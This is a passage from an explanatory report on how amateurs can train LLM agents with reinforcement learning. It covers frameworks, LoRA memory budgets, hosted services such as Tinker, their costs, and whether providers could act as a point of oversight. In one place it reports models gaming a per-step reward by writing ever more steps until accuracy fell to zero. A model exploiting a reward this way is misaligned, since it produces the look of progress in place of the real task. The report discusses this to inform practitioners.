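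The developer can run the job with verl on a cluster, or on the hosted services Tinker and Fireworks, and switch between these training backends by changing one setting. An amateur can therefore change hardware later without rewriting the agent. A run may still behave differently on each backend, since each has its own training software.

The example also shows that the user still has to understand how the evaluator assigns rewards. It gives a reward only if the model's entire response matches the reference answer, so a model that explained its reasoning and then gave the correct number would score zero. This is fine for demonstrating the interface, but on real maths problems it could produce thousands of failed rollouts from a model that was often right, and rLLM would process them as normal.

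OpenEnv's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* applies a similar approach to Pi, an existing coding agent. Pi keeps its own planning, tools and rules for stopping, while a proxy records its calls to the model. The recipe needs two GPUs and three short functions. The first function turns the outcome into a reward, the second selects the turns to train on, and the third separates the agent's real turns from side tasks such as writing a title for the conversation. The functions are easy to write, but a beginner might not realise that the last two are needed.

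### Shared environments

OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face launched in October 2025| as a common standard, tackles a related problem.

Each training library used to need its own connector to each environment. Connecting five libraries to ten environments would take 50 connectors, but with a common interface it would take only 15, one for each library and one for each environment. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes an environment as a package of everything the agent needs for a task, usable in both training and deployment.

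OpenEnv's interface has three basic commands, which start an episode, carry out an action and report the current state. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), a committee that includes Meta, Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Unsloth now coordinates the project. The project deliberately leaves reward design and the training loop to other libraries. OpenEnv therefore saves users the work of connecting an environment, but it does not prevent them from using a badly designed reward.

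Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains that Harbor separates the task, the harness and the sandbox, so a developer can train on the same tasks with different tools. This is useful because a model trained in one harness may do worse in another. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL* is about training open models across real harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex.

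Prime Intellect's Environments Hub supplies environments as packages that users can install and share. In May 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 4,000 environments on its own site, and several thousand more on the Environments Hub and a third collection, OpenReward. Learners can also contribute to these collections. Agarwal, for example, ported two existing benchmarks to the Environments Hub to learn the subject. But porting a benchmark is easier than designing an environment, because the benchmark already includes the tasks and correct answers.

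The standards are also still changing. Hugging Face's environments guide found no settled protocol, and the six frameworks it tested used different names for the same parts. In TRL, the main feature for connecting environments "may change or be removed at any time without prior notice". Brown (2026) still classes *verifiers 0.4.1* as beta software. An amateur who follows a six-month-old tutorial may spend the first day getting its code to work.

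### What the guides teach

Written guides now cover nearly the whole process. OpenEnv's *Tutorials* begin with an environment that takes less than ten minutes and needs no GPU. Later tutorials cover building and publishing an environment, composing a reward and training a model. One shows how to collect successful rollouts from a stronger model, fine-tune a smaller one on them and then continue with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues used this sequence, so even that more difficult method now has a public guide.

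Hugging Face's documentation also shows that a correct script does not guarantee a capable agent. In its lesson on Wordle, a word-guessing game, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to repeat itself less and guess better, but still could not win consistently with its reasoning switched off. A 20-billion-parameter model could, but it needed much more computing power.

Other guides suit narrower needs. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* explains the theory behind the algorithms. *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Waters, 2026) covers using Red Hat's platform to train a small Qwen model to make correct tool calls. *Build Your Own Post-training Pipeline* (Zhou, 2026) teaches the training sequence behind ChatGPT, in which a separate model learns to score answers. That sequence is useful background, but an agent's developer also needs to build an environment and check what the agent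 did in it.

Alex Strick's June 2026 series is valuable because he wrote it while learning. In *How to read an RL framework without believing its README*, he sorts frameworks by which of five parts they handle: tasks, harness, rollouts, rewards and the trainer. He checks a vendor's claims against which parts of the code get regular updates, who funds the project and what its maintainers talk about. He concludes, for example, that the main strength of Nvidia's NeMo Gym is connecting other people's tools, although it appears to do everything.

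Strick had been fine-tuning language models since 2024, yet in *GRPO without the maths* he still asks when reinforcement learning is a better choice than supervised fine-tuning, and how practitioners inspect long agent transcripts. Unsloth partly answers the first question. It recommends fine-tuning to teach the format of tool calls, then reinforcement learning to improve performance, but says the choice depends on the budget, the data and how widely the agent must generalise. Applying that advice to a particular project takes judgement that is hard to get from a guide.

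A competent programmer who worked through this material could probably build a small environment, connect a model and complete a training run on a task close to one of the examples. An unfamiliar task would be much harder, especially if the reward stayed flat. TRL's documentation defines 21 quantities logged during training, including the share of rollouts in groups where every rollout received the same reward, but it doesn't list healthy ranges for them or an order in which to check them.

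OpenAI's *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, a guide that predates language-model agents, warns that "broken RL code almost always fails silently". A sample script in Hugging Face's current documentation has this kind of bug. It trains a model on both maths and coding problems, with a separate reward function for each. The dataset labels the coding problems "code", but the reward function checks for "coding". Neither function would score those problems, so the model would learn nothing from them. Hugging Face advises testing a reward by hand before training, which would expose the mistake within minutes if the reader tried a coding problem.

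## How far do low-rank adapters and memory-saving methods bring the work within reach of consumer hardware?

Training every parameter of an eight-billion-parameter model takes roughly 100 GB of GPU memory, but high-end gaming cards have 24 or 32 GB. LoRA combined with 4-bit weights reduces the requirement to about 6 GB plus working space, so one gaming card can train such a model on short tasks. Long agent tasks are harder to fit because each rollout also needs memory, which neither method reduces.

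### How LoRA works

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. Full training can change every number in them. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, but training adjusts only the *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers in B and A instead of the *dk* numbers in W. The rank, *r*, limits how varied the change to W can be. At rank 1, every column of BA is a multiple of the same column.

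For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, LoRA at rank 16 trains two smaller matrices, A and B, which together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. That is about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 numbers that full training would adjust. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards, the developer can add the product BA to W permanently or keep the adapter as a small separate file.

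### The memory budget

Full training stores several numbers for each parameter. In the usual 16-bit format, the weights of an 8B model take 16 GB. The gradients, which record how each weight should change, take another 16 GB. Adam, the standard optimizer, keeps two running averages per parameter. These are often stored in 32 bits, which adds 64 GB.

With LoRA, only the adapter needs gradients and averages. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports 87 million trainable parameters in a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-8B, so its gradients and averages take about 1 GB. The frozen weights then take up almost all the memory. QLoRA shrinks them by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits, and keeps the adapter at higher precision. Verma gives about 18 GB for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in this format. At the same ratio, an 8B model would take about 5 GB.

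| | Full training | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 5 GB |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Gradients | 16 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Adam's averages | 64 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Total | 96 GB | 17 GB | 6 GB |

Storing the optimizer's averages in 16 bits lowers the full-training total to 64 GB, while keeping an extra 32-bit copy of the weights raises it to 128 GB. Some algorithms also need a reference copy of the model, which adds 16 GB for an 8B model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a figure of 140 GB for a 70B model. LoRA doesn't need a separate reference copy, since switching off the adapter restores the original model.

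Measured memory savings are smaller than the 82% in the table, because training also stores intermediate results for every token it processes. *SRPO* (2026) reports a reduction of 72–73% in one place and 66% in another for the same comparison. The savings still determine what a small team can attempt. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), LoRA training fitted on a single 48 GB card, but full training did not.

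On a typical home computer, the job could fail while loading the model, before training starts. Verma warns that converting the 30B model to 4 bits temporarily needs about 80 GB of disk space and RAM, far more than the 18 GB the converted model occupies.

### Long rollouts and the choice of GPU

The memory budget so far leaves out text generation. To generate each new token, a model uses stored results from all the earlier ones, known as the key-value cache. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

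A 4,000-token answer to a maths problem therefore needs about 0.5 GB. A 100,000-token agent rollout needs 13 GB, and eight at once need 105 GB. Rollouts of this length are realistic. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on office tasks, and its successful rollouts were typically 80,000 to 100,000 tokens long.

The next table estimates how long each of eight simultaneous rollouts could be on common cards. It assumes the cache fills all the memory left after the weights, a rank-32 adapter and 4 GB for everything else. The 32B model is Qwen3-32B, whose cache takes twice as much memory per token.

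| GPU memory | 8B, 4-bit weights | 8B, 16-bit weights | 32B, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 6,000 tokens | does not fit | does not fit |
| 24 GB (RTX 4090) | 14,000 | 3,000 | does not fit |
| 32 GB (RTX 5090) | 21,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 48 GB (A40, L40S) | 36,000 | 26,000 | 10,000 |
| 80 GB (H100) | 67,000 | 56,000 | 26,000 |

These limits are optimistic because, at the longest lengths, the update would need much more than 4 GB. Running fewer rollouts at a time leaves room for a longer cache, but the run takes more hours and the update still has to fit in memory.

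The estimate also assumes that the generator and the trainer share one copy of the weights. If each holds its own, much less memory is left. Verma describes an Unsloth setting that removes the generator's copy during the update. This setting raised the longest usable context from 3,600 to 6,100 tokens for Qwen3-32B with LoRA, and from 42,000 to 47,500 for Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights.

A 24 GB gaming card is enough to train an 8B agent that makes a few short tool calls, like the document-search agent diegocaples trained on an RTX 4090. An agent that reads whole files and works through dozens of steps needs one or more data-centre cards. For amateurs who rent hardware, as tsnewnami did, keeping the number of cards small matters more than owning suitable ones.

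### Faster rollouts with 4-bit weights

QLoRA saves memory but slows training. GPUs can't calculate directly with its number format, so the software has to look up each weight's value first. *QeRL* (2025), a project by researchers at Nvidia and three universities, reports that this slows rollouts by 1.5 to 2 times, and rollouts were already the slowest part of training. QeRL replaces the format with NVFP4, a newer 4-bit format that makes rollouts more than 1.5 times as fast as the usual 16-bit format does. With it, the researchers trained a 32B model on one 80 GB H100.

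Before training, rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 76.3% to 73.4%. After training with LoRA, however, the 4-bit model scored 88.5%, slightly above the 16-bit model's 88.1%. The researchers attribute this recovery to the rounding errors, which make the model's choices more random and so its attempts more varied. When they added more noise, the score rose to 90.8%, close to the 91.2% from full training.

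*QATFactory* (2026) found a smaller benefit on Qwen3-8B, where 4-bit rollouts shortened generation from 37.5 to 28.3 seconds per step. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 50.8% with 4-bit rollouts, compared with 52.1% for 16-bit training. Low-precision rollouts can also make training less stable if the trainer computes the same probabilities at higher precision.

### Why a small adapter might be enough

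*LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is the main evidence that adapters learn well enough for their memory savings to be useful. It comes from Thinking Machines Lab, whose hosted service, Tinker, relies on LoRA.

The argument is that rewards carry too little information to need a large adapter. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example provides information about what to write. In GRPO and similar methods, new information about the task comes only from the reward, and a success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to absorb. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits in each, or about six million bits in total.

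This shows that the adapter has enough capacity to store what the model learns, but training might still fail to find the right values, so the company also tested this in practice. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, searching separately for the best learning rate at each rank. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full training. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's earlier training had included data that helps with maths, making it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They then got the same result with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder collection of problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

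The result depends on two settings. The adapter has to cover all the layers, because adapters on the attention layers alone learned less even with a similar number of parameters. The learning rate also has to be about ten times the best rate for full training, or perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps. The factor of ten held across 14 Llama and Qwen models, though the researchers can't fully explain it.

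LoRA also does about a third less arithmetic in each update. For each weight matrix, full training needs one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and LoRA skips most of the work in one of the backward ones. The total saving is much smaller because LoRA doesn't reduce the work of generating rollouts. If rollouts take three quarters of the computing time, cutting the remaining quarter by a third saves about 8% overall. LoRA saves more money by making it possible to use fewer or cheaper cards.

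### Replications and failures to replicate

Hugging Face's guide of the same title, *LoRA Without Regret*, repeats the comparison in TRL with a 3B model. Over 500 steps, the reward rose just as it did with full training when using a rank-1 adapter, which needed much less memory. The comparison measured only the reward on training problems, so it confirms that the recipe runs properly in TRL but not that the two models would do equally well on new problems.

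*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford course project, tested the information argument. If capacity is what matters, a reward that carries more information should need a larger adapter. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B with three kinds of reward: one for the final answer, one for each reasoning step, and one for each token, based on a stronger model's probabilities. Across 54 runs, rank 1 came within two percentage points of full training with every reward.

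Gernitis concludes that reinforcement learning mostly steers the model towards skills it already has, so the amount of information in the reward hardly matters. The runs may have been too short to settle this. Each lasted 100 steps of 16 attempts, or at most 2.5 million tokens, and even the smallest adapter had about a million parameters. The test also had only 100 problems, which gives a standard error of about five points. With the final-answer reward, the rank-4 adapter scored 46.7%, well below both rank 1 and rank 16, for no obvious reason except noise.

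Rank mattered more on some other tasks. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze used prime-rl to train a 4B Qwen model on alphabet-sort, the list-sorting task that anakin87 also used. Rank 1 was nearly as good as full training. On a second task, putting shuffled sentences back into a sensible order, ranks 1 and 4 clearly trailed ranks 16 and 64 after 100 steps. The gaps were wider still on maths problems with long answers. The reward was still rising at every rank, and kalomaze suspects that small adapters might catch up in a longer run, though an amateur paying by the hour may not be able to afford one.

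*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA raised a 1.5B model's average maths score by two points, while full training raised it by more than four. LoRA at rank 1 produced no improvement. Even the two-point gain is doubtful, because a simple average of the six benchmark scores in the same table is 36.6% both before training and after LoRA. All the methods also used the same learning rate, which was probably not the best one for either LoRA or full training. The study is therefore weak evidence about LoRA's limits, though it is good evidence of the results someone gets by picking reasonable-looking settings and not searching further.

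Kazakov and Javat found that a large adapter can perform worse than a small one. On hard maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored between 73% and 79% at every rank up to 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128. Thinking Machines Lab had trained the same model at that rank without a collapse, so the cause is probably a combination of rank, learning-rate schedule and batch size. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They found that in short runs with models of one to three billion parameters, higher ranks let the model drift further from its starting point.

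### Thirteen parameters and nine dollars

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that trains far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter. TinyLoRA breaks each weight matrix into its main components and recombines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only a few numbers that control the mixture, and many layers can share them. Training 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

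The headline result calls for some caution because another table in the same study, using a baseline from earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, which would leave little room for improvement. Harder tests are more informative. Across six maths benchmarks, training 196 numbers recovered 87% of the gain from full training, but only 29% for a version of Qwen specialised in maths. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen, possibly because Qwen had met similar problems in its earlier training.

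TinyLoRA barely changes what hardware an amateur needs, because a rank-32 adapter already adds only about 1 GB to the 16 GB of frozen weights. Its importance is theoretical, because a change this small can't contain much new knowledge, so most of the ability must have been in the model already.

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) used ordinary LoRA to train a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason, with two 48 GB cards and answers of up to 3,000 tokens. The best version averaged 50.6% on six reasoning benchmarks and cost $9 to train and test. Their advertised gain of more than 20% appears to be over Open-RS2, a model that had all its weights trained and averaged 41.6%, not over their starting model. They also picked the best of several saved versions, and one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems.

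All the experiments and tests together cost $798, which many hobbyists could still afford. This total is the better guide to what a similar project would cost someone who didn't know in advance which dataset and settings would work.

| Source | Model and test | Untrained | Adapter | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gernitis | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 37.5% | 55.0% (rank 1) | 55.3% |
| Yin and colleagues | DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model, six maths tests | 40.5% | 42.5% (rank 32) | 44.9% |
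| *QeRL* | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 76.3% | 88.1% (rank 32) | 91.2% |
| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, six maths tests | 40.3% | 53.2% (196 numbers) | 55.2% |
| Kazakov and Javat | Qwen3-8B, hard maths | not reported | 78.1% (rank 8) | 77.3% |
| Kazakov and Javat | Qwen3-8B, logic puzzles | not reported | 11.8% (rank 8) | 19.1% |

LoRA usually gets most of the benefit of full training on maths, but the logic puzzle result suggests this may not hold for other tasks, though it comes from a single run. A moderate rank seems sensible. Tinker's default is 32, which takes negligibly more memory than rank 1.

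### Do these results carry over to long agent tasks?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answer maths problems in a single response. The information argument should apply at least as strongly to agents. A rollout with 40 tool calls and a single reward at the end still provides no more than one bit of information, so longer tasks give the adapter less to store per hour of computing.

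Mehta and colleagues provide the best practical evidence that LoRA can work here. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters using a rank-32 adapter, first on 3,000 successful transcripts from a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning. The model improved on all five outside benchmarks. Its score on Toolathlon, which tests work with many tools, rose from 22.2% to 31.8%, and its Terminal-Bench 2 score from 44.9% to 47.7%. But they ran the experiment only once, didn't compare it with full training and can't say how much of the gain came from the reinforcement learning. LoRA made the job smaller, but they still used 64 H200s, data-centre GPUs with more memory than H100s, which is far beyond an amateur's budget.

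*TimeWarp* (2026), by contrast, reports that LoRA did much worse than full training for web agents at every rank tested, and that the resulting agents tended to stop early with wrong answers. These agents appear to have been trained to imitate example transcripts. A small adapter has more to learn from imitation than from reinforcement learning, because each token in a transcript carries information, so this finding doesn't contradict the reinforcement learning results. It still matters, because a model that never succeeds at a task usually needs imitation training before reinforcement learning.

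Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a rough rule that the adapter for that stage should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens to imitate. By this rule, a rank-32 adapter on an 8B model could handle about 8,700 transcripts in which the model wrote 10,000 tokens each. Few amateurs will collect that many, so capacity alone is unlikely to stop them. But no study cited here compares properly tuned LoRA with properly tuned full training for reinforcement learning on long agent tasks. It is reasonable to expect LoRA to work for agents, though it may perform worse than full training.

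### What LoRA doesn't save

A smaller adapter does not fix a bad reward. When Gernitis rewarded each reasoning step, the models learned to write more and more steps until they no longer reached an answer, and accuracy fell to zero at every adapter rank and under full training. The developer still has to find tasks of the right difficulty for the model. Qwen3-8B reached 79% on a set of hard problems with LoRA, but Llama 3.1 8B never got above 4% on the same problems with any adapter Kazakov and Javat tried.

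LoRA makes training problems slightly harder to diagnose. Thinking Machines Lab says that people often keep the learning rate from full training when they switch to LoRA, then conclude that LoRA works poorly. The run doesn't crash but learns very slowly, much as it would if the tasks were too hard or the adapter too small. Advice on the correct rate also varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the difference between the two rates at a factor of three, not ten.

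More elaborate adapters can introduce new failures. Yin and colleagues got their best result, 46.6%, from a variant called DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. But another variant, PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the main components of the original weights, reduced the model's score to 0.2%.

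## What can be handed to a hosted training service, and what cannot?

Hosted services can take over nearly all the systems work: finding GPUs, scheduling jobs, recovering from hardware failures and copying new weights to the generator. The user still has to supply the tasks and the reward, choose most of the settings and test whether training improved the model. LoRA is one reason these services are affordable, because customers who train only small adapters can share one copy of a large model in GPU memory.

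The services differ in how much of the training loop they run. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, sells individual training operations. The user writes the loop as a Python program that calls Tinker whenever it needs a GPU. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service runs the whole loop, which the customer never sees. The customer uploads a dataset, defines a grader, and gets back a trained model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the grader scores every response and OpenAI's algorithm adjusts the model.

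### One training step on Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the service as four functions. A user might, for example, want to run one GRPO step with eight attempts at each of eight tasks.

- `sample` generates tokens. The user's program sends the task and receives the model's first command. It runs the command in its own sandbox, adds the result to the transcript and calls `sample` again, until the attempt ends.
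- `forward_backward` computes the gradients. Before calling it, the program scores all 64 attempts and works out their advantages on the user's own machine. It then sends the transcripts and advantages to Tinker, with the tools' text masked out.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the adapter.
- `save_state` stores the state of the training, so that the run can resume later.

The next step's rollouts should come from the updated model, so the program also has to save the new weights for sampling and switch to them. If it kept sampling from the old weights, nothing would crash, but the data would become more off-policy with every step.

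Everything between these calls is the user's code, and Tinker can't check whether it is correct. If a mistake reversed the sign of the advantages, Tinker would train the model to fail more often. Few users need to write the code from scratch, though, because the company publishes a "cookbook" of working examples, including one for agents that search, and documentation that helps AI coding assistants use Tinker.

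### Tinker's first year

Tinker launched on 1 October 2025 and was free at first, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. Thinking Machines Lab began charging for it in November. On 12 December, the company ended the waiting list and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, according to its *Tinker* announcement.

Tinker started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. Thinking Machines Lab has since added more than 20 models and removed many. Its *Models & Pricing* shows that the Llama models were removed in June 2026. They included Llama 3.1 8B, which the company had used for its own LoRA experiments, so nobody can now repeat those experiments on Tinker. By mid-November 2026, the largest model Tinker offered was Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

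Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, reported that from 17 July sampling would cost about 50% more and training about 10% more. Some prices later fell. Sampling from Qwen3.5-9B fell from $1.995 per million tokens under the July increase to $0.807 in November, while the training price stayed at $1.463.

The company's account of its customers is the most useful evidence about skill. It says its first users were "AI researchers with post-training experience" who wanted to avoid managing GPUs, so they already had the knowledge that amateurs lack. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* (2025), a call for community projects, asked for simpler libraries that would let "less experienced practitioners" fine-tune models effectively, which suggests that the company did not consider the four functions enough for them. The company says the community later grew to include many kinds of users, but it doesn't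 say how many were beginners or how many of those succeeded.

### The alternatives

Together AI's post-training service has almost the same design as Tinker. *Together Post-Training* describes a reinforcement learning step as five calls: `sample`, the user's own reward function, `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `weights_sync`, which moves the new weights to the generator. The service accepts programs written for Tinker and, unlike Tinker, can also train all of a model's weights.

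OpenRL is free software that offers the same interface. Google's *Introducing OpenRL* (2026) describes a first version built around LoRA, with full training planned for later. OpenRL runs on Nvidia GPUs, Google's cloud and Macs, and InfoQ (2026) notes that the training loop can stay on a laptop while the heavy computation runs on a cluster. Someone still has to provide and maintain that cluster.

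Prime Intellect runs the training loop, and the user supplies an environment and a short settings file. When the company opened the service to everyone in May (*Releasing Lab*, 2026), it charged by the token and trained LoRA adapters for many customers on shared GPUs. That arrangement lasted about half a year. According to its *Getting Started*, Prime Intellect has retired shared LoRA training and now bills by the GPU-hour, so customers also pay while a GPU waits for a slow tool.

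Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking experiments, launched a hosted version of ART's GPU server in October 2025. The developer's side of ART stays the same.

OpenAI's service required the least knowledge of training, but it is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Training o4-mini cost $100 per hour, and OpenAI scheduled the model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown in October 2026. Microsoft (2026) was still extending o4-mini training to more regions of its own cloud in April.

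| Service | What the user supplies | Status in late 2026 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Training loop, environment and reward | Open to everyone | Per token |
| Together Post-Training | Training loop, environment and reward | Available | Not stated |
| OpenRL | The same, plus GPUs | Free software | The user's own hardware |
| Prime Intellect | Environment, reward and settings file | Open to everyone | Per GPU-hour |
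| ART's hosted server | An agent program and rewards | Launched October 2025 | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Dataset and grader | Closed to new customers | $100 per hour, plus model graders |

An amateur who learned to use OpenAI's service in 2025 would have to start again elsewhere. Code written for Tinker is safer to rely on because several other systems can run it.

### The work that remains

These services do work that would otherwise require specialist knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab handles resource allocation, scheduling and failure recovery, and says it has moved Tinker to newer GPUs twice without interrupting anyone's run. Together AI also decides how to divide a model among GPUs and keeps the generator's calculations consistent with the trainer's. A mismatch between the two can ruin a run, and most beginners wouldn't know to look for it.

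Starting a run has become very easy. NVIDIA's tutorial for Prime Intellect's service takes about 5 to 15 minutes. But Prime Intellect's example file still contains a learning rate, a batch size of 64, a group size of eight and a limit on answer length. Those values suit a small model learning to reverse text and may be wrong for another task. Prime Intellect's guide to choosing models recommends a short run on the smallest model that can exercise the environment, because this exposes mistakes in the settings and the reward cheaply.

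A hosted service can also create new ways to make mistakes. Prime Intellect doesn't save a model's weights by default. Unless the user creates storage and adds a few lines to the settings file, a successful run produces charts but doesn't save the trained model.

On Tinker and Together, users also have to run the sandboxes, which takes serious systems work once dozens of rollouts run at a time. Users are responsible for evaluation on every service. Prime Intellect provides tools for testing a model before and after training, but only the user can decide which tasks to hold back from training and whether the test is large enough.

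During Prime Intellect's trial period, hundreds of users made more than 10,000 training runs, an average of at least ten each. Some of those users were experienced teams doing planned comparisons, so not every repeat run followed a failure. Still, the average suggests that a budget for one run is too small.

### What a small agent run costs

Tinker charges separately for the tokens a model reads, writes and trains on. The charge for reading is the easiest to underestimate, because the model rereads the whole transcript every time the agent takes a turn. Text it has recently processed costs less.

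Consider a run of 100 steps with 64 rollouts per step, or 6,400 rollouts. The task description is 1,000 tokens long, and the agent takes ten turns. It writes 400 tokens per turn, and each tool result adds 600. The transcript at the start of turn *k* is then 1,000*k* tokens long, so over ten turns the model reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 tokens.

Of these, 10,000 are new and 45,000 are repeats that qualify for the discount. The model writes 4,000 tokens, and the finished transcript used for training has 10,400. The next table multiplies these amounts by 6,400 and applies Tinker's November 2026 prices, with each figure rounded to the nearest dollar.

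| Model | Reading | Writing | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $24 | $15 | $29 | $68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $36 | $21 | $97 | $155 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $55 | $34 | $78 | $167 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (2.8 trillion parameters) | $730 | $640 | $2,130 | $3,500 |

On Tinker, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model costs little more than the nine-billion-parameter one because it uses only three billion of its parameters for each token. New users received $150 of credit in July, according to Huynh, which would pay for most of a Qwen3.5-9B run. A small team with some savings could afford even the Kimi run, though it could not train that model at home.

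These totals leave out sandboxes, storage, testing and failed attempts. They also rise quickly with longer tasks. If the agent took 100 turns instead of ten, the run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would cost about $4,900, which is 29 times as much. More than half of that would pay for rereading earlier text at the discounted price, because the amount of rereading grows with the square of the number of turns.

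Renting a GPU can be cheaper for small models. Huynh estimates that an A100 rented at $1.30 an hour can train an 8B model for about $0.09 per million tokens, compared with $0.44 on Tinker. He works for Beam, which rents out GPUs, and his figure assumes the card is always busy with supervised fine-tuning. By those numbers, renting would be cheaper if the card were busy more than about a fifth of the time, though Huynh puts the threshold for single-machine jobs at 40–50%. The card sits idle whenever an agent waits for a tool or a beginner looks for bugs, so paying by the token is often cheaper for an amateur's first attempts.

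### What a provider can see and refuse

Tinker's users keep their environment and reward code on their own machines, but everything the model reads or writes passes through the company's servers. The company also receives the advantages, the scores that show which attempts the user wanted to encourage. Anyone reading the transcripts could usually work out what the agent was learning to do. Prime Intellect can see more because it also runs the environment.

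Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, by automated or manual review. The company can remove content, and it can immediately suspend an account that breaks its rules or creates a security risk. It promises not to train its own models on customers' data.

Identity checks vary between services. At launch, OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini only to verified organisations, as Chris McKay reported for Maginative. Tinker's terms require accurate account details, but this is a much weaker safeguard unless someone verifies them.

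The provider's control mostly ends when the customer downloads the trained weights. Huynh reports that Tinker can export a standard adapter or a complete merged model, and that either will run on other hardware. Prime Intellect also lets customers download their weights, but they have to convert the files to use them with other software. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned models on its own servers, so it could withdraw them, and it set dates for doing so.

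A model's licence can still apply after someone downloads the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own open-weight models and any modified versions, and bans uses such as making weapons or malicious code. But the company cannot monitor what people do with a model on their own computers.

### Could hosted training be a point of oversight?

Hosted services would be a good place to intervene for a regulator who wanted to stop people turning simple tools into agents. There are few of them, they have payment records, and they can stop a run before it finishes. Agent training is also easy to recognise, because the transcripts are full of tool calls and results. Intent is harder to judge, because an agent that administers servers uses many of the same commands as one that breaks into them.

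Providers currently have no reason to refuse such work. They advertise agent training, and Tinker's cookbook includes instructions for it. Oversight of this kind would probably require a law obliging providers to check customers and reject certain jobs. The law would have to cover enough providers that a rejected customer couldn't take the same program to a competitor.

The main objection is that anyone can host the interface themselves, so no provider could now take it back. SkyRL released an open version of Tinker's backend on 6 October 2025, five days after Tinker's launch, and built the interface into its main framework in February 2026. Thinking Machines Lab encouraged this by listing "a clean self-hosted implementation" among the projects it hoped to see. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Google's version now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation,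 which also oversees the widely used cluster software Kubernetes.

However, self-hosting brings back the systems work and limits the size of the model. Even with 4-bit weights, Kimi-K3.1-Pro would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 H100s can hold, before counting memory for rollouts. An amateur who lost access to Tinker would probably have to give up on a model that large, but could continue training an 8B model on a single rented GPU with much the same code.

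Rules for hosted services would therefore most hinder people with few systems skills and anyone who wanted to train the largest open-weight models. They would do much less to stop a competent engineer with a small model. A company that rents out bare GPUs could also check its customers' identities, but it would not normally see their transcripts, so it would find it much harder to tell agent training from other jobs.

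## Why do training runs collapse, and can a small team prevent it?

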